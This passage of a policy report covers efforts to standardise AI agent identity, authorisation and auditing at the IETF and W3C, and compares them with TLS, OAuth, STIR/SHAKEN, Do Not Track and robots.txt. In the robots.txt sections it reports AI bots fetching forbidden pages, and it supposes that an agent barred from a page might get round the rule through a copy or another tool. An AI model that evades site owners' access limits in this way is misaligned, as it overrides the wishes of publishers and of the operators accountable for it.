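Neely reports that a parliamentary committee addressed legal responsibility on 24 November 2026. It recommended that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent does a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. Neely concludes that because the agent can't be a defendant, the quality of the records becomes a problem for the business that uses it. A company with poor records may be unable to prove that its agent stayed within its limits. But a company that expects to be at fault has a reason to keep as few records as it can, and a voluntary standard does little to change that.

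### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz posted their first draft on 18 May 2026, four days before the deadline for requesting a BoF session at the IETF's July meeting. They circulated a draft charter and asked for quick comments. Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with the groups working on WIMSE, OAuth, SCITT and RATS, which he considered both good and bad. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, on the SCITT mailing list, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would establish their identities. Kühlewind answered that the new group would rely on other groups for this, and added a sentence to the charter saying so.

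Pamela Dingle of Microsoft co-proposed the session. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested up to two hours for about 100 expected attendees, with the aim of forming a working group. The request argued that existing logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture part of what happens, but that companies have no shared way to connect the parts. The only entirely new work it listed was a data model for the records. The rest would extend or adapt existing standards.

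The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The public history of Kühlewind's request gives no reason. Fossati's concern about overlap may have played a part, but that is a guess.

The September revision broadened the proposal by removing "AI" from the title and describing a general auditing system for complex delegated work, with AI agents as the main use. It also regrouped eleven planned specifications under six headings.

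AUDIT then got its BoF at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda for the 90-minute session barred presentations of particular solutions. The technical part was to begin with the difference between logging and auditing. Jonathan Rosenberg was to present a case involving an ordinary user, Warren Kumari one about setting up cloud services for a company, and Nick Steele one about auditing audio and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter was to follow, and then questions to the room.

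Neither the answers to those questions nor any decision to charter a group has been confirmed. The architecture is still an individual draft, which will expire on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz update it.

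## What standing does an individual proposal have, and how quickly can it gain more?

Like many other proposals on agents, Kühlewind and Birkholz's auditing architecture is an individual draft, meaning that no IETF working group has adopted it. Nobody at the IETF judges the technical merit of such a draft before its authors post it, so it represents only their views, though it can look much more official.

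*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) sets out a complete system for identifying agents, giving them authority and taking it back. The June version is about 230 pages long and covers everything from registering an agent to scoring its reputation. Its first page has the label "Intended status: Standards Track", a status that authors choose themselves, and a standard sentence calling Internet-Drafts working documents of the IETF. Neither means that the IETF supports AIP. The word "Independent" appears at the top only because Singla lists no employer.

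A draft's file name normally shows whether a working group has adopted it. Adopted drafts are normally renamed to start with "draft-ietf-" and the group's name, as in draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Singla's draft, draft-singla-agent-identity-protocol, lacks that prefix. Nottingham, who sits on the Internet Architecture Board, said in a July 2026 talk, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, that unadopted drafts "have no IETF status", and added that even the prefix shows only where a document is in the process, not how much weight it carries.

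Drafts expire after six months, but authors can keep renewing even the ones that nobody else wants. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) lists several drafts that had been around for more than 20 years. The oldest had reached revision 38 after 22 years and 8 months.

### Independent Submissions

People can also confuse an individual draft with an Independent Submission, which doesn't need a working group's support because the Independent Submissions Editor decides whether to publish it as an RFC.

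In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, Hood (2026), who works for a company called Nomotic, proposes that agents switch from HTTP to a new protocol with commands such as BOOK, DELEGATE and ESCALATE. The document is headed "Independent Submission", which shows the route Hood has in mind but not that the editor has accepted it. The April version was due to expire on 29 October.

Several rules keep a published Independent Submission from passing as an IETF standard. Under RFC 4846, the editor can seek expert reviews and reject a document, and can publish it only under a lesser label than standard, such as Informational or Experimental. Under RFC 5742, the IESG checks the document for conflicts with the IETF's own work. The IESG can ask the editor not to publish a document that might disrupt a working group, get around IETF procedures or extend an IETF protocol without the necessary review, but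 the editor makes the final decision. If the document becomes an RFC, a notice on its first page states that it is not a candidate for any level of Internet Standard. Christian Huitema, Jon Postel and Steve Crocker gave a similar warning about the whole RFC series in 1995, in *Not All RFCs are Standards* (RFC 1796).

Most of these protections take effect only near publication. Hood didn't need a conflict review to post AGTP. In such a review, the IESG would have a lot to examine, because AGTP needs its own network port, a new kind of web address and several new official registries, and it overlaps with the work of DAWN, WIMSE and agentproto.

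Hood also warns that pending patent applications may cover some mechanisms, including the "birth certificate" that each agent's identifier comes from. The draft offers a royalty-free licence and describes the core protocol as free to implement. But every AGTP operation relies on that identifier, so a company would want a lawyer to review the patent issue before building on the protocol.

### How many drafts get adopted?

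The IETF received 3,274 differently named drafts in 2025, by its own count, and published 208 RFCs, or about 16 drafts for every RFC. This ratio isn't a success rate, because most of those RFCs started as drafts in earlier years and a draft that changes its name on adoption can be counted twice. Huston gives more useful long-run figures of 39,719 drafts and 8,225 RFCs between June 1989 and early 2024, or about one RFC for every five drafts.

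Marcelo Santos, a researcher in Brazil, has been reconstructing the histories of drafts to see where they stall. Early results suggest that a draft's fate depends largely on whether a working group adopts it, according to an abstract in the IETF's July 2026 agenda. That fits how the process works, since a draft without a group usually has only its author to move it forward. Some apparent differences between regions also change once Santos takes adoption into account.

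There is no reliable total for drafts about AI agents. *The IETF has 11 competing agent discovery drafts* (Global Chat, 2026) counted 11 drafts in April 2026 on how agents should find and interact with websites. Hayes later reported 12 drafts behind the DAWN proposal, eight of them from July. Neither is a strong source, and both cover only discovery. Anyone making a full count would also have to decide whether to include general drafts on identity or authorization that mention agents in passing.

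Confirmed adoptions are much rarer. For example, the Web Bot Auth working group has adopted Meunier and Major's draft on signing automated web requests, and the WIMSE working group has adopted the AIMS draft on agent identity and authorization.

### How AIMS found a working group

AIMS went from individual draft to working group document in about six months. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo traces the idea to the IETF's Montreal meeting in November 2025, though the article gives the year as 2024. People kept designing new agent identity proposals from scratch, even inventing their own token formats. Lombardo and Pieter Kasselman thought that most of the necessary standards already existed and that engineers lacked a guide to combining them.

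In January 2026 the two wrote *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a precursor to the AIMS draft. They posted the AIMS draft on 2 March with two more authors, Yaroslav Rosomakho and Brian Campbell. The four worked for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity.

Later that month, Kasselman and colleagues took their proposal to DISPATCH, an IETF session that helps decide where new proposals should go. They listed the outcomes they hoped for: sponsorship by an Area Director, adoption by an existing group such as OAuth or WIMSE, or a new group.

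Meanwhile, Kasselman and colleagues kept revising the draft and adding authors. Nick Steele of OpenAI had joined by the second version, dated 30 March, and Aaron Parecki of Okta by the third, dated 1 June. On 3 June they made their case to WIMSE, the group that handles workload identity, at a meeting between the main IETF gatherings. According to the IETF's minutes, they argued that agents are workloads and so belong with that group. Bu (2026) took part in a review of the draft on the group's mailing list that week.

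WIMSE still hadn't adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, AIMS, when the group met in Vienna in July. The session's agenda listed AIMS under "Non-WG Proposed Work", with ten minutes to present it. By 9 September, its IETF page showed that WIMSE had adopted the draft and that draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it.

The draft was fairly easy for WIMSE to accept because it relied heavily on documents the group was already writing and didn't require the group to invent a protocol. The authors also knew the group well. On the same Vienna agenda, Rosomakho was scheduled to present WIMSE's document on identifiers and Campbell its document on proof tokens. A newcomer with an equally good idea would probably have had a harder time.

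AIP and AGTP propose much more. Singla reuses existing technology, including decentralized identifiers and OAuth, but a working group that took on AIP would also take on registries, approvals, endorsements and reputation scores. AGTP has grown with each revision. Hood has added payment to merchants, suspended sessions and links to blockchain naming systems, and there has been no group to rule any of it out of scope. A charter like DAWN's, which excludes most of what people want, annoys its supporters but prevents this kind of growth.

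AIMS isn't a standard either. Its intended status is Informational, so it could become an RFC without becoming a standard. Although AIMS has a working group's backing, its intended status is lower than the one Singla chose for AIP.

### A W3C group in two days

At W3C, a proposer can get an official-looking group much faster. Aaron Adolfo Grego proposed the Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group on 22 April 2026, and it launched on 24 April, according to W3C's *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026). It had the required five supporters, including Grego. The addresses on Yasskin's email about the launch show that at least two of the five were from the TrustLayer Foundation, whose work the group planned to draw on.

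W3C can move this quickly because it isn't judging the proposal. The announcement states that hosting a group does not imply endorsing it. Yasskin asked about overlap with the IETF's Web Bot Auth group after the launch, whereas the IETF asks about overlap before it charters a group.

Another Community Group connects the W3C and IETF routes. In *For review*, Jackson (2026) proposed a charter for a group on sharing AI agents' memories between systems. The group would write usage guides, a test suite and mappings to laws such as the EU AI Act. The protocol would stay outside the group in an Internet-Draft, draft-saihm-memory-protocol, which its backers hope to publish as an Independent Submission. The SAIHM Project, which shares its name with the protocol, is the group's convener and first chair.

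While the Independent Submissions Editor considers the draft, the charter would bar the group from writing a competing specification. Jackson wants to avoid two rival versions, which is sensible, but the restriction also means that members who find a serious flaw in the protocol can't fix it themselves in a W3C document.

Jackson openly states that the group's reports will not be W3C standards. But a company could one day truthfully advertise that its product passed a W3C-hosted group's tests for a protocol posted at the IETF, even if neither organisation had reviewed the protocol.

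### From first draft to RFC

Most of the work on a proposal comes after adoption. In a random sample of RFCs approved in 2018, the average time from first draft to publication was three years and four months. Working groups accounted for two years and ten months of this. IETF-wide review and editing each took another three or four months.

Huston's 2024 estimate is much longer, at six to eight years, which is about four times as long as the process took two decades earlier. The two estimates differ too much for a confident forecast. AIMS would become an RFC in mid-2029 at the pace of the 2018 sample, but in 2032 or later at Huston's pace.

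Other research also finds that the process has slowed. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin and colleagues, 2021) studied 8,711 RFCs and about 2.4 million emails. It found that recent RFCs took longer and went through more draft versions. They also placed more requirements on implementers and had more complex links to other RFCs, so they may be harder to write. Castro (2022), from the same research team, reported a threefold increase in time to publication. Ramirez (2025), in *Behind the drafts*, reported that the number of RFCs published each year was falling and has been studying the mailing lists to find out why.

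Developers can build on a draft before it becomes an RFC, though. The Model Context Protocol already takes its authorization rules from OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. An adopted draft can be useful years before publication if the group keeps its main design stable, but the group may still change it after developers have built on it.

### What open drafts are good for

An individual draft is an easy way to find out whether an idea is any good. Kühlewind and Birkholz heard within days that their auditing proposal overlapped with other groups' work. AIMS also identified gaps in existing standards, and people started filling them. For example, Lombardo describes a newer draft, OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, that addresses CIBA's trouble with approvals in the middle of a task by letting the service the agent is using ask for the approval.

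Lombardo lists four such follow-on drafts as evidence that the approach is catching on. Three of them have at least one AIMS author, so some of this is the same people continuing their own work. The work is still useful, and they didn't need anyone's permission to start it.

Outsiders can easily misread these documents. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* was about the first version of AIMS, which was then the opinion of four engineers, and the IETF had issued no such instruction. A hotel chain's purchasing manager who read only that headline might reasonably start demanding certificates from every supplier. Aembit, another security company, correctly included the heading "A Draft, Not a Standard".

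Under the IETF's rules, set out in Bradner's 1996 text, companies shouldn't claim to comply with an Internet-Draft, and buyers shouldn't refer to one in a request for proposals. An online guide, *The life of an RFC*, credits the compliance rule with killing "a whole class of commercial mischief". That seems optimistic, because the IETF can't punish a company for making such a claim. Singla's draft has a section on what a claim of conformance to AIP should contain. Such sections are normal in finished specifications, but a vendor could use this one while AIP is still a draft.

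### Who reads all this?

These documents need reviewers, most of whom get no extra pay for the work. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts submitted during the last 7 days* (2026) listed drafts totaling 4,918 pages for one week in mid-November. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take more than 160 hours. Nobody has to read everything, and the total includes long-running work unrelated to agents, but several groups need the people who understand identity and authorization at the same time.

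AI tools make it much easier to add to what IETF participants have to read. In February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general mailing list about messages that people seemed to have pasted from a language model. Hilliard, quoted in a reply by Moriarty (2026), pointed out that a model's answer takes seconds to send, while a specialist needs real time to read it and respond. Hilliard expected this to burn people out. Job Snijders warned that it could become "a volumetric attack on WGs" (working groups).

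By July, Nottingham was describing groups "flooded with AI-generated drafts" and some participants that appeared to be bots. A long draft used to be decent evidence that its author was serious, but Nottingham thinks it is now weaker evidence. The IETF's authority comes from its experts, so its openness could become a weakness if they get fed up and leave.

*Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026), the one attempt to measure the problem, found only limited machine-like style in 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026, and it didn't seem to be growing. Software calculated statistics about a sample of each text, such as average word length, and four AI models then rated the prose.

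Drafts associated with DMSC, the proposal on collaboration between agents, had the highest median AI-detection score, 56%, compared with 12% for a group that works on a compact data format. This doesn't show that AI wrote half of the DMSC drafts. There were only 14, and Jiménez attributes the ranking to subject matter, because drafts about abstract frameworks use the kind of prose that detectors flag. Detectors also more often flag text by writers whose first language isn't English.

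These results don't really contradict Nottingham. Jiménez measured style, not authorship, and thought people were using AI more often but tidying up the text before submitting it. The method also can't detect a well-written draft whose author doesn't understand it, which is probably the kind that takes reviewers the most effort.

Banning AI tools would sacrifice their benefits. Nottingham points out that they can translate a contribution into English or help a busy engineer catch up on months of discussion. Nottingham has also built a tool that lets a model search the IETF's records, so that before posting a proposal, a newcomer can ask what objections it is likely to face. If people used it that way, reviewers might see fewer bad drafts.

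In an exchange that Moriarty also quoted, Brian Carpenter suggested a lighter rule under which authors would tick one box if they had used AI and another to confirm that they had personally checked the output. John Levine expected the people with the worst drafts to lie, especially if an employer pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. *LLM Email Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), an individual draft, proposes guidance for emails, slides and other discussion. It leaves out Internet-Drafts, partly because other IETF rules already cover them.

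Nottingham's most promising suggestion is that a group should discount drafts until its members have agreed on the use cases. Authors would then have to show that a problem is worth solving before asking anyone to read 200 pages about the solution. Groups would need to apply this with some flexibility, since a short draft is often the clearest way to explain a problem.

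## What do earlier standards show about speed, adoption and enforcement?

If reviewers find time for the proposals on agents, some may become RFCs around the end of the decade, but developers could still ignore them. Earlier standards dealt with problems that agents raise again. TLS addressed how to secure a connection, OAuth how to lend out access, STIR/SHAKEN how to show who is calling, and Do Not Track and robots.txt how to ask software to respect someone's wishes. TLS and OAuth became part of almost everything people do online, while Do Not Track changed very little.

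### TLS: browsers that refuse old versions

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check the site's certificate. It began as a product of Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s. Netscape released it in 1995 as SSL 2.0, found serious flaws, and replaced it with SSL 3.0 a year later. Microsoft had a rival design. The IETF formed a working group in 1996 and published TLS 1.0 in January 1999, with only modest changes from SSL 3.0. Tim Dierks, one of the editors, later recalled that the group made some of those changes and chose a new name so that the IETF wouldn't seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's protocol.

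The work on TLS 1.3 is a better guide to how long the IETF needs today. According to Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)*, Eric Rescorla presented a wish list for it in August 2013 that included faster connection setup, encryption of more of the opening exchange, and the removal of old features. The first draft followed in April 2014 and the RFC in August 2018. By then TLS 1.2 was ten years old (Meynell 2018, *Deploying TLS 1.3*).

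Equipment already in use caused much of the delay to TLS 1.3. TechTarget's *How are middleboxes affecting the TLS 1.3 release date?* blamed middleboxes, which are devices such as company firewalls that sit between a browser and a website and inspect the traffic. Some of them cut the connection when it used a version number they didn't support. Hanno Böck, who writes a newsletter on web encryption, also attributes the delay to faulty devices. The engineers eventually made TLS 1.3 connections identify themselves as version 1.2 and give their real version in a separate field.

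Late in the process, banks raised a different objection, that TLS 1.3 removed a key exchange method they used for monitoring. The method let a company record its own traffic and decrypt it later, but it would also let a thief who stole a server's key read years of recorded traffic. The IETF approved the 28th draft without it in March 2018, after a process that The SSL Store's *The IETF has FINALLY published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* (2018) compared to a soap opera.

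Developers began deploying TLS 1.3 before the standard was finished. Cloudflare had supported it since 2016, SecurityWeek reported, and when the RFC came out, Firefox was already shipping the final draft, while Google and Facebook were running TLS 1.3 on their servers. Trials like these revealed the middlebox problem while the group could still change the design. The IETF's *TLS 1.3* (2019) described adoption as growing rapidly a year after publication.

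The major browser makers also dropped old versions of TLS before the IETF formally retired them. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Only around 1% of connections still used those versions, so the companies risked little, while a site that didn't upgrade would lose nearly all its visitors. Mozilla switched the old versions back on for a few months in 2020 because some government sites with COVID-19 information still needed them, then removed them that summer. The IETF retired both versions in March 2021.

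### OAuth: popular first, safer later

OAuth also started outside the standards bodies. In 2007, developers from several web companies, including Twitter's Blaine Cook, wrote OAuth 1.0 because each site was inventing its own method. In 2009 they fixed a flaw that let attackers trick someone into approving the attacker's access. The IETF published the repaired version as an Informational RFC in 2010, when a working group was already writing OAuth 2.0.

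The IETF did not publish OAuth 2.0 as RFC 6749 until October 2012. Three months earlier its editor, Eran Hammer, had resigned and taken his name off the document. Hammer complained that large companies had turned a simple protocol into a framework with too many options, and that it had replaced the signatures of OAuth 1.0 with bearer tokens. The RFC partly supports his complaint about options, warning that it is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". In the AAuth proposal for agents, Hardt, who saw the RFC through to publication, now makes the same complaint about bearer tokens.

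Developers adopted OAuth 2.0 after Facebook built its main developer interface on a draft of it in 2010. App makers who wanted access to Facebook accounts had to use it. The companies that hold the accounts have enforced OAuth ever since. In 2022, for example, Google stopped most apps from signing in to personal accounts with just a username and password, and Microsoft began to do the same for its business email service.

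Security improved much more slowly. The 2012 standard allowed an app to collect a user's password and trade it for a token, which defeats much of the purpose of OAuth. The IETF forbade this in January 2025 in RFC 9700, a Best Current Practice that also requires authorization servers to check exactly where they send a user's browser after sign-in. Engineers had known about many of these weaknesses for years, but an insecure option in a popular standard is hard to withdraw because existing products depend on it.

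### STIR/SHAKEN: signed calls, and about as many robocalls

Criminals can make a phone display a number that isn't theirs, such as a bank's, which is called spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN adds signatures to phone calls to counter this. It is the closest precedent for agent identity because the phone network also lets strangers contact one another through chains of companies.

The IETF's STIR working group, formed in 2013, wrote the protocols for signing caller ID and published the main ones in 2018. Two telecoms industry groups wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how phone companies use those protocols. The industry also set up a governance authority, the STI-GA, to decide which companies can get certificates. In its annual report, STI-GA (2026) says that one reason for leaving this to industry was the ability to react quickly. Congress made the system mandatory in the 2019 TRACED Act, and the Federal Communications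 Commission (FCC) gave the large phone companies until the end of June 2021 to install it.

The phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and adds one of three grades. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

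STIR/SHAKEN coverage is still incomplete after five years. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls reaching the company's customers were signed, the highest share it had recorded. The system works only on phone networks that use internet technology, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature. TNS (2025), which sells call-screening services, reported that 84% of traffic among the biggest carriers was signed and verified, and that the rate was far lower for other traffic.

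*Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) measured adoption by company rather than by call. Only 44% of the 9,242 companies that had filed with the FCC said they had fully installed the system, down from 47% a year earlier. Some of the drop may be due to companies reporting more honestly, because the FCC had just introduced a $10,000 penalty for false filings.

Did unwanted calls fall? The records disagree, partly because they measure different things:

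- **All robocalls.** The call-blocking company YouMail estimates between 50 and 55 billion a year over the past five years, and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. This includes wanted calls, such as appointment reminders.
- **Scam and telemarketing robocalls.** Using YouMail's figures, Murray and colleagues report a rise from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the 2019 average. In July 2026 the figure was 2.13 billion, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported, so the increase may have reversed.
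- **Complaints about robocalls.** The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) shows a drop from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024, then a rise to 1.6 million in 2025.

The complaint data are the most favorable evidence for STIR/SHAKEN, but the complaints are unverified, and people may have stopped reporting calls. YouMail's founder also told CBS News that robocalls had declined considerably until late 2023. Call signing probably explains only part of that decline, because phone companies were also blocking more calls at the time, and in 2022 the FCC ordered them to stop carrying one operation's car-warranty calls, which had numbered in the billions. Five years of mandatory signing have not produced a lasting fall in unwanted calls.

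One reason is that phone companies award the grades to their own paying customers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The American Bankers Association found an A or a B on more than half of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare providers. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice, after accepting its customer's word that the customer was entitled to the numbers.

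Some of the bad grades are honest mistakes or come from confusion about the rules. A phone company may sell service to a reseller, which sells it to another reseller, so the company that signs a call may never have dealt with the caller.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules on grading, checks on the companies that pass calls along, and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks. ATIS, one of the two groups that wrote SHAKEN, had cautioned the agency in a related proceeding that "[s]tandards are not a proxy for regulations." That seems right, because the two groups could define an A grade but couldn't stop a company from giving one to a good customer whose calls didn't qualify.

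### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a very simple standard. A browser added `DNT: 1` to each request to signal that the user didn't want to be tracked, and the website decided how to respond.

Privacy researchers built a prototype of Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user, in 2009, and Firefox offered it in 2011. Other browsers followed quickly, and W3C formed a working group that September. The group spent years arguing over what counted as tracking and which data advertisers could still collect. In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting didn't express anyone's choice, which gave them a defensible reason to ignore it. Their main trade group left the W3C talks in 2013. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without a finished standard,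 citing a lack of deployment. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because trackers could use it to help recognise a particular browser.

A coalition of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. It looks almost identical, with the browser sending `Sec-GPC: 1`. But California's privacy law already gave people a right to stop businesses selling their data, and the state's rules required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid way to use that right. In August 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. W3C had not made Global Privacy Control a standard at that point. Colorado began requiring businesses to honour it in 2024, and California will require browsers to offer such a signal from 2027.

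The law also supplied a definition, which the Do Not Track group never agreed on. In California, the signal means a business may not sell or share the person's data. This rule covers less than many Do Not Track supporters wanted and protects only people in places with such a law, but a company's lawyers can work out whether the company complies.

### Robots.txt and AIPREF

Robots.txt is a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading web servers, and people agreed on the format over a mailing list within months. It worked as an informal convention for 28 years before the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The RFC states that the rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler can read the file and still fetch the forbidden pages.

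Search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt because they needed websites' cooperation, and websites wanted the visitors. AI companies have a weaker incentive to obey it, since a person who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the site.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the first large controlled test of compliance with robots.txt. They collected traffic from 36 websites over 40 days and, on one busy site, put up three versions of the file in turn. Bots were less likely to comply with the stricter versions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. A bot may therefore appear compliant mainly because a site's robots.txt restricts very little.

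TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has published more recent figures. In the first half of 2026, it found, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetched forbidden pages on about half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt*. The figure for Anthropic's Claude-User was 9% in Europe and 26% in North America, and for Perplexity-User it was 13% and 26%. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and some of these visits may come from impostors, since any program can use another's name. Low figures can also be misleading, and PPC Land points out that a new bot may have few violations simply because few sites have heard of it and named it.

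ChatGPT-User visits a page when someone has asked ChatGPT a question. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a user started them. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. Koster's 1994 convention doesn't cover such visits, because a program then was either a crawler or a browser. Maria's travel agent is a bit of both. If she could open a hotel's price page herself, it is hard to see why her agent should be barred from it, but a hotel could have good reasons to treat ten thousand such agents as a crawler.

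The IETF's AIPREF group is trying to update robots.txt for AI. It wants to give publishers a shared vocabulary for preferences, such as "do not use this page for training", and a way to attach them to a page or put them in robots.txt. The group won't create technical enforcement, and IETF notes from its March 2026 meeting compare the work to robots.txt. According to Flanagan, the group also doesn't try to authenticate crawlers or determine whether an AI system has respected a preference.

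Even so, participants have found it very hard to agree, mainly on how to treat AI systems that use a page to produce an answer rather than train on it. Paul Keller of Open Future co-edits the vocabulary, and Open Future (2026) describes two positions that "proved to be irreconcilable", after which the editors kept a broad category for such uses. The group had planned to finish around August 2025, but its last call failed. According to the chairs' IETF slides, many new participants joined after the group seemed close to agreement, and only then did it become clear how strongly people disagreed. The new target was August 2026. That month's draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

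Publishers and AI companies have reason to fight over the wording of a preference standard now, even if nothing enforces it yet. Both know that a court or regulator could later give the words legal force, as happened with Global Privacy Control.

### The cases compared

| Standard | First version | Time to a finished standard | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Netscape, 1995 | 4 years; TLS 1.3 took another 5 | Browser makers | Secures most web traffic |
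| OAuth | Developers at several web companies, 2007 | 5 years to OAuth 2.0 | Companies that hold the accounts | Became the usual way to give apps access, with insecure options that lasted over a decade |
| STIR/SHAKEN | IETF and telecoms groups, from 2013 | About 5 years | The FCC and the body that controls certificates | Signatures on about 55% of calls, with no lasting fall in unwanted ones |
| Do Not Track | Privacy researchers, 2009 | Never finished | Nobody | Most sites ignored it |
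| Global Privacy Control | A coalition of researchers and companies, 2020 | Not finished when enforcement began in 2022 | State regulators | A binding opt-out in some US states |
| Robots.txt | Martijn Koster, 1994 | 28 years | Nobody | Search engines mostly obey it; AI bots vary widely |

When standards bodies finished a standard, they usually took four or five years, even when they started from a working design. This is in line with the averages for RFCs in general. Removing a bad design took longer than writing it. TLS 1.0 stayed in browsers for 21 years, and the IETF took 12 years to forbid OAuth's password option. An agent standard that permits weak credentials as a temporary measure could still have them until about 2040.

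### Does working code have to come first?

SSL, OAuth and robots.txt all had users before the IETF published specifications for them. But engineers wrote most of STIR/SHAKEN before phone companies had deployed it, and a law then required the companies to do so. Without a law, a standard is much more likely to be adopted if it describes something people already use.

Do Not Track shows that running code isn't enough, though. Every major browser could send the signal, but very few websites acted on it, and doing so would have lost them money. Signed statements from agents would likewise have little effect if hotels didn't read them.

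A standard based on deployed code also inherits that code's mistakes. By the time people understood OAuth's weaknesses, it was too widely used to change quickly. TLS 1.3 avoided some of this because browsers tested drafts on real traffic and then replaced them, so the working group learned from deployment before committing to a design. Developers of agent protocols could do the same, as long as they are willing to discard early versions.

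### Is a gatekeeper necessary?

Robots.txt worked for about 25 years without a gatekeeper, meaning a party that can refuse those who don't conform, because search engines and websites needed each other. The convention weakened when AI companies arrived with different interests. This is a bad sign for safety rules, which matter most for operators who would rather not follow them.

Enforcement speed also depends on the kind of gatekeeper. A browser tests every connection automatically and can refuse a site in a fraction of a second, while the FCC has to collect filings, send warnings and hear replies. The FCC removed 1,203 phone companies from the network on a single day in August 2025, according to Murray and colleagues, but it had first warned many companies repeatedly over several months.

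Phone companies would cut off many innocent callers if they rejected every unsigned call, because 45% of calls still arrive unsigned. Browsers stopped accepting old versions of TLS only when about 1% of connections still used them. Refusal therefore works best when adoption is nearly complete, and something else has to drive adoption before then. Access to Facebook and Google accounts did this for OAuth, and a legal deadline did it for the phone system.

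Sometimes a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, can change the technology instead of asking for cooperation. After Do Not Track failed, Safari and Firefox began blocking many tracking cookies themselves. Advertisers found ways around some of the blocking, but they couldn't ignore it. A spending limit on agents would work the same way if the payment company checked it.

### Does verified identity improve conduct?

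Under STIR/SHAKEN, the standard for signing phone calls, providers grade each call they sign from A (highest) to C. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. This gives some support to the idea that signing improves callers' behavior, but doesn't show it, because honest companies calling from their own numbers would be expected to get more A grades anyway. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls also had little trouble getting the top grade, with an A on 71% of their signed calls.

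Other standards have the same limit. A TLS certificate proves that a browser has reached the site at a given address, but by 2021 more than four in five phishing sites had one. Facebook could identify the app that collected data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but gave it far too much access through its developer interface. About 270,000 people approved the app, and it gathered data on up to 87 million.

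Identity does make it easier to find whoever is responsible. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. But identifying a carrier is useful only if someone then stops doing business with it, and other companies often keep accepting calls from carriers with known bad records because they earn money on each call.

Several agent proposals rely on self-grading, as STIR/SHAKEN does. Under AIMS, travel.example would vouch for its own agent. Delegation to subagents also resembles the resale of phone service, where the company that signs a call may know nothing about the caller. An agent standard would work better if the hotel could see what kind of check was behind a credential, and if the checker faced consequences when it was wrong.

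### Where agents differ

Agents are an easier case than phones in one respect. Most are new and run on servers that a company can update in a day, whereas some phone networks still use equipment that can't carry a signature.

Agents also change faster than anything in the table, and the companies behind them revise their protocols every few months. TLS 1.3 could take five years because TLS 1.2 was good enough in the meantime. A standard for agents could be obsolete before its last call, as the Vienna debate over sessions suggested.

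A crawler company that decides to obey robots.txt can program the check once, and the crawler will run it every time. A company that runs an agent can't be as sure of compliance, because an agent told that a hotel's price page is off limits might look for a copy elsewhere or use a browser tool that doesn't check the file. The company might intend to comply and still break the rule, so penalties that work on operators could have less effect on what their agents do.

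The biggest difference is probably that an agent can pass for a person using a browser. A website can't hide an old version of TLS, because the browser and the site must agree on a version before exchanging anything else. A hotel website trying to refuse unidentified agents would have to guess which visitors were software, and would sometimes turn away humans.

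## Who could make an agent standard binding, and who is represented when it is written?

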